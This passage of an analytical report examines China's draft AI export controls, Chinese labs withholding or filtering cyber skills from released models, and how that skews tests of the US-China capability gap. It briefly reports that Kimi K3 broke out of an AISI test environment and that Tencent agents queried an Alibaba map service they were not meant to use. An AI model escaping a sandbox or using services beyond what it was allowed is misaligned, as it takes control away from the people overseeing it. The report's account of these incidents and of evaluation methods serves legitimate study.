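The fear of misuse is probably genuine. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said on 1 September that frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Many Chinese state companies have weak security, so a powerful hacking model on the open internet would threaten China too. The AI companies had also seen their own systems act in unintended ways. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. In October Tencent had to explain why its AI agents had sought information from an Alibaba map service when they weren't meant to. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said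 models' cyber ability would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

The same document also covers solar panels, memory chips and the source code of large models, which fear of misuse doesn't explain. Charles Li of the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber-capable models as "strategic assets". *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, an approving commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, similarly argues that China used to worry about being cut off from foreign technology and now has leading technologies of its own to guard. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping treats protecting intellectual property as part of national security, so officials may not see much difference between preventing misuse and guarding China's technology.

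The automatic licences are evidence against the idea that Beijing wants to keep its best models at home. A government determined to do that wouldn't promise to approve open-source releases almost as soon as companies file the paperwork. But Beijing could withdraw the promise later, and it would know from the registrations which releases were coming.

Commercial advantage best explains why Alibaba withheld Qwen's weights. Companies charge customers to use their models, and publishing the weights lets others sell access to the same model. In July, three months before the draft, ChinaTalk already described Qwen as closed and noted that Chinese developers had begun closing models to make money. The draft suits that business because it does not restrict paid online access. Commercial advantage explains less well why Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' skills, since both still planned to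 give the weights away. They may have hoped that safer models would be easier to sell abroad, since American lawmakers were already investigating companies that used Chinese models.

Several observers see the draft as a response to the United States. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News described it as a counterattack against American chip controls. The Straits Times notes that China made a similar move in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told the newspaper that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a reply to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

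The ministry denies this, saying the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country. The unprecedented registration system makes "routine" hard to accept, but retaliation doesn't fully explain the revision either. Relations were improving in October, when the two governments were setting up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, and the American rule on rented chips came only afterwards. Beijing could be acting both to prevent misuse, which fits the ban on malicious code, and to protect valuable technology, which seems to better explain the thresholds for large models.

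### What tests of released models now miss

If companies publish weakened models, testing them gives only a lower bound on what the companies can build. K3.1 Pro is the clearest example because Moonshot itself reported a better score for a version it did not release. It is unclear whether Moonshot fully trained that version or still has it. Training two complete models of this size would take a lot of computing power, and Moonshot is reportedly short of chips.

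A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the lag. The filter reduced the odds of success by a factor of

(0.905 / 0.095) / (0.810 / 0.190) = 2.2

GPT-5.5's odds of solving one of CAISI's hacking puzzles were just under 3 times those of Opus 4.6, which came out two to three months earlier. A filter of this strength could therefore hide up to about two months of progress. If Moonshot were actually four months behind, testers might report a lag of about six months. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ. American models also improved unusually fast that spring, so the same filter would hide more months of progress in a slower period.

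A growing public lag could mean that Chinese labs are falling behind or that they are withholding more. Comparing programming and hacking scores can help distinguish the two, because a chip shortage should hurt both, whereas filtering should mainly hurt hacking. Filtering would not explain K3.1 Pro's large deficit on a general index such as Artificial Analysis's. Distillation is harder to rule out because, as The Decoder suggested about Kimi K3, a model trained on Claude's filtered answers could also be good at programming and poor at exploits.

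Testers could get a more accurate result by training a filtered model briefly on hacking tasks before they score it. If K3.1 Pro quickly caught up with GLM-5.3, its low score without that training would be a poor measure of what Moonshot or a state with the weights could do. This wouldn't work for Qwen, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model. American companies switch off their outer safeguards for CAISI, but Alibaba is unlikely to do that for an American agency, so a test of Qwen would probably measure the restricted service that ordinary customers get.

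None of this shows that the Chinese state has a stronger model. In July, before the draft, four ChinaTalk writers guessed the chance that China would keep its first Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. GLM-5.3's release a month later suggests that China did not do this at the level of Mythos Preview, but it could still do so with a later, stronger model. The writer who gave 45% argued that a secret model would be easier to hide than a mine or factory, although China has only a small circle of top researchers to build one.

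### How American companies restrict their models

American companies also keep their most cyber-capable models from the public, but they mostly restrict access instead of removing cyber skills. Anthropic left Mythos Preview able to build exploits and chose who could use it. Moonshot and Tencent let anyone use a weaker model, which small organisations can run themselves. Moonshot says this helps those organisations secure old systems that nobody else examines. But removing cyber data also makes a model less useful to these defenders, unless the developer can separate repair skills from attack skills as neatly as Tencent claims.

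The governments' rules differ for a similar reason. The American directive in June, since lifted, stopped foreigners from using two closed models online. China's draft would control the transfer of weights, which is how most leading Chinese models reach foreigners, but would still allow online use.

Outsiders also know more about the models that American companies hold back than about those that Chinese companies do. AISI and CAISI tested Mythos Preview and published its scores, so they use it as the standard for measuring Chinese progress. No outside tester has published a score for Moonshot's unfiltered version, and the company's 90.5% comes from a private benchmark with no published results for American models.
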